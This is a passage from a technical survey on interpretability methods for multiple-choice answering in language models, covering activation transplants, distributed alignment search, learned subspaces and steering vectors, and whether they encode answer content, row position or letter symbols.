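The donor and recipient prompts can ask the same question about different facts, as in the example with the red and green boxes, so that transplanting the request changes nothing. Preference questions usually have no such facts to change, but the experimenter can remove the model's favourite from the donor's list. Suppose a model prefers coffee to tea, and tea to any other drink. The donor prompt asks which drink it would like but doesn't list coffee, so the model picks tea. The recipient prompt asks the same question and lists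 both. If the transplant carries only the request, the model still picks coffee, but if it carries a code for tea, the model should print the recipient's letter for tea.

When the donor and recipient share a question, however, a transplanted request looks the same as a failed transplant, so telling them apart requires two different questions. In the example below, the donor question is which animal is the largest, and the model picks dog. The recipient question is which animal is the smallest, and the model would normally pick ant.

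| Row | Donor: largest? | Recipient: smallest? | What would make the recipient choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. cat | A. ant | no effect |
| 2 | B. mouse | B. horse | the request, "largest" |
| 3 | C. rabbit | C. dog | the content, "dog" |
| 4 | E. dog | D. rabbit | the row, fourth |
| 5 | D. frog | E. fox | the symbol, E |

Repeating this transplant at every layer would show where a selected answer replaces the request, because the recipient's answer would change there from B to another letter. An experimenter who tested only a layer where the answer is B would learn what the request was, but not how the model represents the answer it selects.

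### When a transplant has no effect

A failed transplant is evidence against a code only at the site tested, under the procedure used. The model may still hold the code at another layer or position, and even nearby tokens can differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The vectors for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the first of the four fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, but were clearly separate at the last. A transplant could therefore fail at the first token but succeed at the last.

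Probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to which layer to transplant. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that their probes were most accurate at layer 26, but adding a vector to the residual stream shifted the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22. The experimenter should therefore test a grid of layers and positions fixed in advance. If a transplant covers only a few attention heads, the experimenter should also try transplanting the whole residual stream vector at the same layer and position. Variengien and Winsor found heads in Pythia that helped retrieve the city of a story only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. Transplanting the output of one of these heads would have little effect on the model's answers for most stories.

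Positions can also be misaligned when prompts differ in length. One option may take a single token and another three, so the fortieth token could end the second option in the donor prompt and begin the third in the recipient prompt. This problem affects transplants inside the list of options but not those at the last token.

Researchers handle unequal token lengths in several ways. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs with different numbers of tokens, which is safe but restricts the choice of words. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens within each segment of the prompt and discards samples where the padding changes the model's scores too much. David and Fomin line up the final tokens of two names.

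Rios-Sialer and colleagues match anchor points in the two prompts and interpolate linearly between them. If two anchors are 10 tokens apart in the donor and 15 apart in the recipient, the sixth token after the first anchor in the recipient corresponds to the fourth in the donor. This keeps the overall layout aligned but can pair the middle of one word with the start of another. If a transplant fails with interpolation but works on prompt pairs of equal length, misalignment probably caused the failure.

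A transplant may also fail because the recipient has copies of its own answer at several positions, and later layers can read the copies that the experimenter left in place. Or the information may not yet have reached the position under test. Variengien and Winsor suggest that their early transplants had no effect because the request was probably still at the tokens of the question. To check for copies, the experimenter can replace several positions at once, or block attention from the last token to the positions left unchanged. If two positions have no effect separately and a large effect together, the model probably has a usable copy at each.

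A transplant can also fail because the vector conflicts with its new context. Quirke averaged activations from worked examples to make a *function vector*, which represents a task, and added it to Qwen's residual stream. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80% in prompts that left the task open, but stayed at zero in prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite.

The corresponding multiple-choice test would use a recipient prompt that asks for the colour of a box but doesn't describe the box. If the transplant works there but fails when the prompt describes the box as red, later layers can read the vector, but the recipient's own information outweighs it. Success without the description would show only that the model can use this representation, not that it normally relies on it.

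A transplant may also fail because the later layers can't turn the transplanted code into an answer. Wessel made a function vector for the ABA pattern and added it to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. When nine retrieval heads in later layers were switched off, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. In multiple choice, a vector could carry "green" while the model fails to find green's letter. An experimenter can test for this by also letting the recipient answer in words. If the transplant changes the word but not the letter, it carried the content and the model failed to match that content to a letter.

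After these checks, a null result can still exclude effects above a certain size. In one of Quirke's tests, the model had to calculate expressions such as (a + b) × c, and the experimenter added a direction that separated plus from minus. The model gave the answer for the other operation in none of 32 trials in each direction. If the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be

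(1 − p)³²

This is 2.5% when p is 10.9%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The 30% effect that Quirke had said in advance to look for is therefore very unlikely here.

Such a bound means little if the intervention was too weak to have an effect. Like *Test, then Route*, Quirke therefore counted a run's result only if it met certain conditions, including a measurable change in the output. In the test with (a + b) × c, the vector changed the output strongly in one direction but barely in the other, so the null result in the second direction is less informative.

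### What counts as one observation

Four options can be reordered with 24 letter assignments and 24 row orders, which combine into 576 mappings per question, so 50 questions give 28,800 recipients. These are not independent tests, because if the model has an unusually strong preference for one answer to a question, it will probably behave similarly under many of that question's mappings.

A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

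n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per question, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same question. With 50 questions, 24 mappings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 runs carry about as much information as 96 independent runs. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each question, then calculate uncertainty across questions. Runs can also be correlated when the same donor appears in many pairs. David and Fomin's 84 transplants, for example, come from seven days and two new orders, so they are better evidence about this calendar than about lists in general.

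Researchers should also test each pair in both directions, swapping donor and recipient. If moving green into the red-box prompt works 90% of the time and the reverse works 10% of the time, the 50% average hides the difference. That difference may arise because the model encodes green more strongly than red, or because it favours one of the letters.

Swapping the donor and recipient prompts does not always reveal a letter bias. In the earlier box example, green is option D in the recipient's list and red is option D in the donor's. A content code therefore predicts D in both directions, and a model that tends to answer D would pass both tests. Across the experiment, each letter should be the predicted answer equally often.

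Experimenters often keep only questions that the model answers correctly, so that they know which content the donor vector should carry. If they require a correct answer under every mapping, they favor the questions where order matters least. Suppose a model uses a content code on 40 of 100 questions and always answers these correctly. On the other 60, it uses a pointer and has a 70% chance of answering correctly under each mapping, independently of the others. An experimenter who requires correct answers under four mappings keeps all 40 content-code questions but only about 14 of the pointer questions (60 × 0.7⁴). The share of questions with a content code rises from 40% to 74%. Requiring correct answers under all 24 possible mappings would remove almost all the pointer questions.

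David and Fomin's results include a milder case. Besides replacing the day, they replaced the number of steps to count forward, and kept only pairs where the model was right for both numbers. Gemma-31B followed the donor's number every time. But it got only 57% of questions about the new order right when it had to answer directly, so the filter probably removed many pairs. Variengien and Winsor filtered more lightly, dropping model-task combinations with accuracy of 70% or less.

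For preferences, the equivalent filter keeps only questions where the model chooses the same content under every mapping. This can remove most of the data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between two investments, only one of which could meet a stated deadline. The model picked the one that would miss the deadline 47–53% of the time, mainly because of its position in the list.

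The experimenter doesn't need the filter if they record what the model chose in each donor run and base the prediction on that content, as He and Wu did with their donors' outputs. The experimenter can then report results separately for questions with stable and unstable choices. If transplants follow content only on the stable questions, the model may encode clear choices by content and close ones by row.

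## Learned subspaces, and whether they transfer to new answer symbols

When a whole-vector transplant makes the recipient print the donor's letter, that letter may have overridden a usable code for "green" in the same vector. A narrower transplant can reveal such a code by replacing only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen *subspace*, which is the space spanned by a set of directions:

h′ = P·h_D + (I − P)·h_R

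As before, P projects onto the chosen directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the formula becomes

h′ = h_R + ((h_D − h_R)·u) u

This measures how far the donor and recipient differ along u and moves the recipient by that amount, leaving everything perpendicular to u unchanged.

### A swap in two dimensions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why the choice of direction matters. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It first rotates the inputs by 20°:

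h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It then outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the recipient's inputs are (0, 1), so its vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and its output is "false". We want to replace only its first input with the donor's, which is 1. The recipient's second input is already 1, so a successful swap should change the output to "true". The table gives h₁ + h₂ and the output for two donors.

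| What the swap replaces | Donor (1, 0) | Donor (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 1.28, false | 1.88, true |
| First neuron, h₁ | 1.88, true | 1.54, false |
| Direction u = (0.94, 0.34) | 1.88, true | 1.88, true |

The whole-vector swap also copies the donor's second input, so it gives the wrong result when that input is 0. Swapping the first neuron happens to work for one donor, but each neuron mixes both inputs. Only the swap along u copies the first input alone. A language model could similarly store the row of the chosen option along one direction and its letter along another, with both spread over all the neurons.

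### How the search works

In the small network, u follows from the weights. In a language model the experimenter has to search for it, and Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to do this. The experimenter starts with a hypothesis, such as "this vector holds the row of the chosen option", and works out what the recipient should answer for each pair of prompts if it is true. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of the vector and uses the first k rotated coordinates as the subspace. It replaces the recipient's values for those coordinates with the other prompt's, rotates the vector back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the expected answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed.

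The experimenter normally chooses k by trying several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that also learns the size of the subspace.

Transplanting a learned subspace can separate row from letter better than transplanting the whole vector. Muratore and Mathis tested this at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B, on 44 pairs of colour questions in which the donor and recipient had different letters on the row of the donor's answer. After a whole-vector transplant, the model answered with the recipient's letter for that row in 45.5% of pairs and with the donor's letter in 13.6%. Transplanting only a 16-dimensional subspace found by DAS raised the first figure to 77.3% and lowered the second to 5.3%.

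The training pairs determine what the search can find. If the donor and recipient always share one answer mapping, the search can't distinguish a code for the content from one for the row or the symbol.

A subspace can also pass while holding something simpler than the hypothesized variable. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that seemed to hold whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But part of that subspace held the identity of a word, with an IIA of 98%, so the subspace held the two words rather than the result of comparing them. A similar search in a network trained to detect equal pairs did no better than chance, which suggests that this network had stored the result of the comparison. In multiple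 choice, a subspace that passes for the winning option might similarly hold the options that later layers compare.

### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

Gradient descent looks for any swap that produces the expected answer, whether or not the model normally uses that part of the vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

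h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero.

We now swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a donor with input 5 into a recipient with input 1. Donor and recipient differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0). The swap changes the recipient's vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so its output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, so the swap seems to have changed the input from 1 to 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because v combines the first unit, which differs between the two runs, with the second, which affects the output. Swapping either unit alone would have left the output at 1.

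Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave milk to someone, and should complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names in the layer-8 MLP (the small network that works on one position at a time) and another in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, where 100% closes the gap and more than 100% reverses it.

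| Place of the swap | All of it | Learned direction | Learned direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the "unread part" lies in directions that the output matrix maps to zero. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on this part, and copying the whole MLP activation had no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, every direction is read by some later component, so they instead removed the part that three important attention heads do not read, which barely changed the result.

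The residual stream is a safer place for swaps because every update at a position passes through it, so earlier components there cannot bypass the swap. Most swaps in multiple-choice experiments are made there. But a direction learned in the residual stream may still not be one the model normally uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of the paper this reply answers. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later components ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a part that those components don't read. In the three-unit network, they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives an output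 of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit's direction appears to fail the test, even though everyone agrees it is faithful.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. When the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as the swap formula requires, the recipient's vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and its output is 5. The third unit therefore passes the test. The disputed direction v also passes, because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1) and both remainders lie along it, so the small network can't be used to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would let v take the third unit's role. They point out that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components.

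Wu and colleagues also note that swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually contribute to the answer, and that three shifts of this size would together change it. The objection also doesn't apply to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where the learned directions did change the answers. That effect disappeared when the unread part of the directions was removed.

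*Test, then Route* describes testing on new answer words as a direct antidote to such misleading subspaces. This is a good test of how general a subspace is, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that subspace. For example, the MLP direction found by Makelov and colleagues still had its effect on sentences with new names, objects and templates. A subspace therefore needs to be tested both for how general it is and for whether the model normally uses it.

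### Non-linear maps can do the computing themselves

A rotation is a linear map, but the same kind of swap works with any invertible function. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general method of transforming the vector, exchanging some of the new coordinates, and transforming it back. Such a function can itself create the variable it is supposed to find in the vector.

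Consider a vector that holds only the letter and the answer mapping, coded as in the earlier probe example (s is +1 for A and −1 for B, and m is +1 if green has the letter A and −1 if red does). Later layers simply print the letter in s. The model has no separate code for the colour, but the map

(s, m) → (s·m, m)

creates one, because s·m is +1 exactly when the choice is green. We can reverse the map by dividing the first coordinate by m.

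Suppose the donor chooses green, which is listed under A, so s and m are both +1. The recipient chooses red, which is also listed under A in its own list, so s is +1 and m is −1. After the map, the donor is (+1, +1) and the recipient is (−1, −1). Exchanging the first coordinate changes the recipient to (+1, −1). Reversing the map then gives s = −1, so the model prints B, which is the letter for green in the recipient's list. The swap would follow content for every such pair, even though the model only passes on a letter, because the map combined the choice with the recipient's mapping, which the later layers were supposed to do.

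Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) develop this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. *Test, then Route* cites their paper as evidence that optimised swaps can succeed even on randomly initialised models, which haven't learned the task. Muratore and Mathis cite the same paper as their reason for using only linear maps.

Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the risk of finding structure the model never learned, but doesn't remove it. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed in small networks, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the search had more random structure to choose from. Language models have wide residual streams, so a useful control is to run the same search on an untrained model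 of the same size.

### A perfect subspace for one pair of words

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar tested generality more strictly. Their whole-vector transplants had shown that the vector carried first the truth value of a rule's condition and then the answer word. They wanted to know whether the step between the two had its own subspace, a "router" that could connect a truth value to whatever words the rule supplied.

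They trained subspaces of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions on donors whose rule swapped "dog" and "cat". In each model, they used the layer where the vector begins to follow the answer word. They then kept each subspace fixed and used it to swap between prompts whose answers were "fox" and "owl".

| Model | Layer | IIA, dog/cat | Answers changed, fox/owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 23 | 100% | at most 1.3% |
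| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 100% | 0% |

The dog/cat scores come from 32 items that were not in the training data. A run with 100 test items in Gemma-3-4B gave 98–99%. Without the second pair of words, these scores would have looked like strong evidence for a router in all three models.

In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace learned from English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages when the answers were still "dog" and "cat". It changed 97–100% of answers in Tamil and about 99% in Chinese. It therefore depended on the two answer words and hardly at all on the language of the rule.

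The learned subspaces seem to hold different information in different model families. Thavarasa and Sukumar compared each subspace with the average difference between vectors that lead to "dog" and vectors that lead to "cat". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.15–0.39 in the two Gemma models, so their subspaces partly overlap with a direction for printing one word or the other. In Qwen the similarity was only 0.01–0.09, so its subspace was specific to the pair of words in some other way.

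Training on a single pair of answer words does not favor a subspace that also works for other pairs. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore trained a subspace on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together in Gemma-3-4B. Even a single direction reached 100% on both pairs, but no subspace, whatever its size, changed more than 0.9% of answers for "fox"/"owl". Transfer to "flag"/"approve" was erratic, at 0%, 46%, 7% and 32% for subspaces of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions. These words resemble "block" and "allow" in meaning, so the partial transfer probably occurs because the model represents similar words in similar ways.

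One direction can thus work for two pairs of words but not for a third. Training on many more pairs might still produce a general subspace, and a router could exist at another layer or in a non-linear form. The results do show that a subspace can have perfect IIA on held-out questions and still be useless for new answer words.

The truth value is a better candidate for an abstract code. In the layers before the answer word became dominant, copying a learned truth direction from the donor moved the difference between the two words' scores 67% of the way to the donor's value, compared with 3% for a random direction. Copying only this direction from a "dog"/"cat" donor into a "fox"/"owl" recipient would test whether it keeps its meaning when the answer words change.

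### Learning a subspace from the model's own answers

DAS needs an expected answer for every training pair, which usually comes from a small program that solves the task. Preference questions have no correct answer to compute, so Muratore and Mathis developed *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI), in which the experimenter specifies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how they should change after a swap.

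When the search is for a code for the row, the list consists of the prompt's own four labels in the order they appear. The recipient should match the donor's probabilities row by row. If the donor run gives its second label 82% of the probability that falls on the four labels, training pushes the recipient to give its own second label the same share, whatever that label is. The search for the subspace is otherwise much like the one in DAS, with prompts paired at random.

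Because the targets come from the model, PSI can also learn from questions the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on ordinary science questions in Gemma-2 2B, then tested them on 111 pairs where the model had answered the donor question incorrectly. After the swap, the model gave the donor's answer to the recipient question in 85.9% of pairs with the PSI subspace and in 72.1% with a subspace trained on the correct answers. The two questions in each pair were different, so the text of the donor's answer was normally missing from the recipient's options. The swap must have moved either a row or a letter, which can't be distinguished when both prompts label their options A to D in order.

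PSI and DAS performed about equally well on the benchmark's colour questions with the same training budget (90.2% and 91.7%). PSI's main advantage is therefore that it needs less information from the experimenter.

### Changing the labels of donor and recipient separately

Muratore and Mathis then tested whether their subspaces depended on the labels. They froze subspaces trained with capital-letter labels at the last token after layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B. They then relabelled the donor's and recipient's options separately, using lowercase letters or digits. A swap counted as successful if the model printed the recipient's label for the row of the donor's answer. For example, if the donor's answer was third and the recipient's options were labelled 1 to 4, the model should print 3.

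The table gives the success rates on 150 pairs. The learned subspaces come from PSI, DAS and a version of PSI trained only on the model's top answer.

| Labels | Learned subspaces | Whole vector | No transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase in both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Digits in donor, capitals in recipient | 92.4–95.8% | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| Digits in recipient | 45.3–49.3% | 7.3% from capitals, 49.3% from digits | 32.0% |

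When both prompts used the original capitals, the whole vector scored 75.3%. The learned subspaces scored 89–92% in a separate evaluation on 122 of the benchmark's pairs.

The floor is again about a third, because the answer's row doesn't change in one of the three groups of pairs. A random subspace scored about the same. The swap scored 45.3–49.3% for recipients with digits, but if pairs with an unchanged row kept their score of 96%, it succeeded in only about 20–26% of the pairs where the row changed. By the same reasoning, it succeeded in at least 89% of such pairs when donors had digits and recipients had capitals.

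A narrower swap helps because swapping the whole vector can carry over the donor's letter. When the donor had capitals and the recipient had digits, the recipient printed the donor's letter in 44% of pairs, even though that letter was not in its own list. The learned subspaces seem to exclude most of the information about the letter. When the donor had lowercase labels and the recipient had capitals, swapping any of these subspaces never made the recipient print the donor's lowercase letter.

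When the donor prompt uses digits, Gemma stores the row in a form that also works in a prompt with letters. The code therefore doesn't depend much on the donor's labels, though its effect depends on the recipient's. Gemma answers 95% of the questions with digits correctly, but it evidently doesn't rely on this subspace alone. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar difference in Chinchilla, where the heads that copied the right letter seemed to contribute nothing when the labels were digits. Gemma's pointer therefore keeps its meaning across the tested letter labels but only partly across the change from letters to digits.

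Muratore and Mathis could also write a row into the subspace without a donor. They trained a small controller together with the subspace, and the model gave the label in the requested row 94.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% when they used the same controller in a random subspace. This is further evidence that the subspace represents rows.

None of these results shows an invariant code for content, because a transplant that carries only the content is scored as a failure on the benchmark whenever the answer's row changes. A high score requires the recipient to switch from the right answer, such as "brown", to whatever is in the donor's row. The subspace is therefore a pointer by the experimenters' definition of success. A content code could exist elsewhere in the same vector, but this search was not designed to find it.

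### What a subspace must pass for each claim

The tests on answer words and labels suggest how much an experimenter should hold back from training. The requirements depend on the claim.

| Claim about the subspace | What the test should change | What the recipient should print |
|---|---|---|
| It selects between particular answer words | Questions and wording | The donor's word |
| It holds a symbol under every mapping | Contents, rows and pairs of symbols | The donor's symbol |
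| It holds a pointer under every mapping | Contents, symbols and kinds of label | Its own symbol in the donor's row |
| It holds content under every mapping | Rows, symbols and the contents themselves | Its own symbol for the donor's content |

For a pointer, the training set could use the letters A to D, and the test set could use X, C, P and A, then digits. The order of the letters must vary, or "second row" and "B" will always refer to the same option. The donor and recipient should also have different symbols in the same row, as in Muratore and Mathis's test.

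To find a subspace for content, the training pairs need the same variety of mappings as the data for a probe, and the test should again use new mappings. The hypotheses that the subspace encodes content, row or symbol, or that it has no effect, must each predict a different letter, as in the example with the red and green boxes. A subspace trained to find a row will fail this test, so the experimenter has to train a new one, using the letter that the content hypothesis predicts as the target.

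The test must also include new contents, because a subspace trained only on green and red may separate those two words and nothing else, as the one for "dog" and "cat" did. The experimenter could train on six colours and test on two others. Success would support a claim about colours, but extending it to answers in general would require testing other kinds of content, such as animals or policies.

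New contents make this test harder than the test for a pointer. A pointer in a list of four options has only four values, which fit into three dimensions, but the number of possible contents is unlimited. A small subspace may fail on a new content because the model stores that content in other directions, even if the later layers would handle it the same way. The experimenter can check this by training on more contents with a larger subspace. If the score on new contents rises as the training set grows, the first subspace was probably too narrow. If it stays near zero while the score on the training contents is perfect, the search is probably finding a separate solution for each set of words.

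## Steering vectors tested under changed answer encodings

A transplant copies a state, or part of one, from a single run, whereas a steering vector is usually an average over many. A common way to build one is *contrastive activation addition*, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. The experimenter collects pairs of prompts that differ in some property, subtracts one state from the other, and averages the differences:

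v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

During a new run, the experimenter adds the result at a chosen layer and position, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Steering is identical to a transplant when α = 1 and the vector comes from a single pair and is added to that pair's own h⁻, because adding h⁺ − h⁻ to h⁻ gives h⁺. A steering vector averages many such differences and is applied to a prompt that was in none of the pairs.

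Gao and colleagues built their vectors from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. Every prompt used to build a vector listed the options as "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and the researchers took the state at the last token before the answer. Averaging removes whatever varies between pairs, such as the boat and the cooking. But the target is always "expected", always C and always third, so the vector from taboo to expected could contain three differences:

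v ≈ (expected − taboo) + (C − A) + (third row − first row)

With the same list, all three make C more likely, so a large gain doesn't show which of them the later layers responded to.

### One vector under six mappings

Gao and colleagues built one steering vector for each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) from up to 2,048 pairs of prompts. They did this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They fixed the vectors, layer, position and strength (0.8) before testing any new answer list. They then tested each vector on up to 512 new pairs under all six ways of assigning the labels to A, B and C.

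They scored the same runs in two ways. The *content effect* (their "semantic-label effect") is the change in the log-probability of the letter that now stands for the target label, minus the change for the one that now stands for the source label. The *symbol effect* (their "extraction-index effect") is the same difference, calculated for the letters that stood for these labels when the vector was built.

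Take the mapping in which A is normal, B is expected and C is taboo. These are the letters that each effect compares:

| Contrast | Symbol effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo to normal | B minus A | A minus C |
| Taboo to expected | C minus A | B minus C |
| Normal to expected | C minus B | B minus A |

Suppose the vector from taboo to expected changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C by −2.0, −0.4 and +1.0 on one prompt. The symbol effect is the change for C minus the change for A, 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0. The content effect is the change for B minus the change for C, −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effects of random vectors of the same length, then averaged over prompts, contrasts and models. For this mapping, the average symbol effect was 3.07 and the average content effect was −0.97, a difference of 4.04. Relative to the random vectors, steering multiplied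 the odds of the old target letter over the old source letter by about 22 (e^3.07). It multiplied the odds of the intended label over its source by about 0.38, which moved the models away from the answer the vector was meant to promote.

| A / B / C | Symbol effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
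| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The symbol effect and the content effect are equal by definition under the original mapping, and the symbol effect is larger under every other mapping. Part of this difference could be an artefact, because when two labels swap letters, the content effect for the contrast between them is the negative of the symbol effect. Gao and colleagues removed these contrasts and still found that the symbol effect was larger.

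The table also gives a rough estimate of how much the symbols and contents each contributed to the original gain. Suppose a vector adds S for the symbols and K for the contents, half of each by raising the target and half by lowering the source. In the last three mappings, where two labels swap letters, the interference between S and K cancels over the three contrasts, so the column averages estimate S as 3.63 and K as 0.92. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the measured 4.63, so about four fifths of the gain came from the symbols or their rows.

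The same estimate predicts a symbol effect of 3.17 and a content effect of −0.89 for the two mappings in which every label changes letter. The measured symbol effects are close to the prediction, but the content effects (−0.33 and −0.97) agree less well. The vectors therefore seem to carry some content, but the symbol part outweighs it.

### Letters, other symbols and rows

In that test, A was always in the first row, B in the second and C in the third. To separate the effect of symbols from that of rows, Gao and colleagues used their full set of 108 conditions, which also vary the row order and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3). They matched symbols by their order in each set, so a vector built to favour C counts as following the symbol if it favours Z or 3. The *row effect* compares the symbols that are now in the original rows of the target and source.

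In the worked example, X means "expected", Y means "taboo" and Z means "normal", and the options are listed in the order Z, X, Y. For the vector from taboo to expected, the content effect compares X with Y, the symbol effect compares Z with X, and the row effect compares Y with Z.

| Model | Content effect | Symbol effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
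| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol effect is larger than the row effect in every model, so rows can't explain most of the earlier result. The symbol effect is also larger than the content effect in three models. In Qwen, the content effect is larger than the symbol effect by 0.65, and the row effect is also substantial.

Confusion about the new lists does not explain the pattern. The averages include only combinations of model, mapping and symbol set in which the model correctly answered at least eight of nine questions such as "Which identifier means taboo?" The models' accuracy on the task itself was only 47–51%, where guessing gives 33%. But on the 309 pairs that a model answered correctly under all six mappings, the symbol effect still exceeded the content effect by 0.43 on average.

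The symbol effect depends heavily on which symbols the prompt uses. In Mistral it falls from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. In Qwen it falls from 2.66 to 1.55 and 0.43. The vectors therefore act mainly on the letters A, B and C, with a weaker effect on other symbols at the same place in their set. Gao and colleagues warn against reading this weaker effect as evidence that the models represent an abstract index.

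This dependence may also help explain the exception. When Gao and colleagues tested only A/B/C in fixed rows at the same layer, and measured changes in probability instead of log-probability, Qwen's results also favoured the symbols. So whether Qwen counts as content-following depends partly on the symbols and the measurement scale.

### Where the letter effect arises

Gao and colleagues repeated the A/B/C test at four depths, with vectors of equal length. The table shows how much the difference between two options' probabilities changed.

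| Depth | Gain under original mapping | Symbol effect after remapping | Symbol minus content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the network, the steering vectors favour an answer's content slightly over its symbol. From 62.5% of the network's depth onwards, they favour the symbol on average, though this shift happens later in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama and Mistral. The gain under the original mapping does not reveal the shift. The shift fits the order seen in transplants, where a code for the printed symbol appears in later layers than codes that still depend on the recipient's list of options.

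The vectors' effects also depend on having the option list in the prompt when the vectors are built. Gao and colleagues built a second set from states at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, and added them at the same place as before. The symbol effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, and lengthening the vectors did not restore it. The content effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so the earlier states did not produce a usable content vector. One possible reason is that they added the vectors too late in the network for the remaining layers to match a content to its letter.

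They then looked for the part of the original vector responsible for the effect. At the last token, they calculated which small changes to the state would most alter the differences between the letters' scores. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of this sensitivity. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the symbol effect. The rest of the vector kept 1.0% of the effect.

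Some concentration is expected, because the experimenters chose directions that change the letters' scores. But random vectors of the same length within those directions had an effect of only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for this part of the steering vector. Removing this part did not reveal a stronger content effect, so most of the vector's length had little influence on the answer by any measure they used.

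A vector built directly from these sensitivities, using examples of taboo or expected behaviour only as prompts, had nearly twice the symbol effect of the ordinary steering vector (0.417 against 0.215). A vector that only promotes a letter can therefore produce large gains under one mapping.

### Answer-format features at the last token

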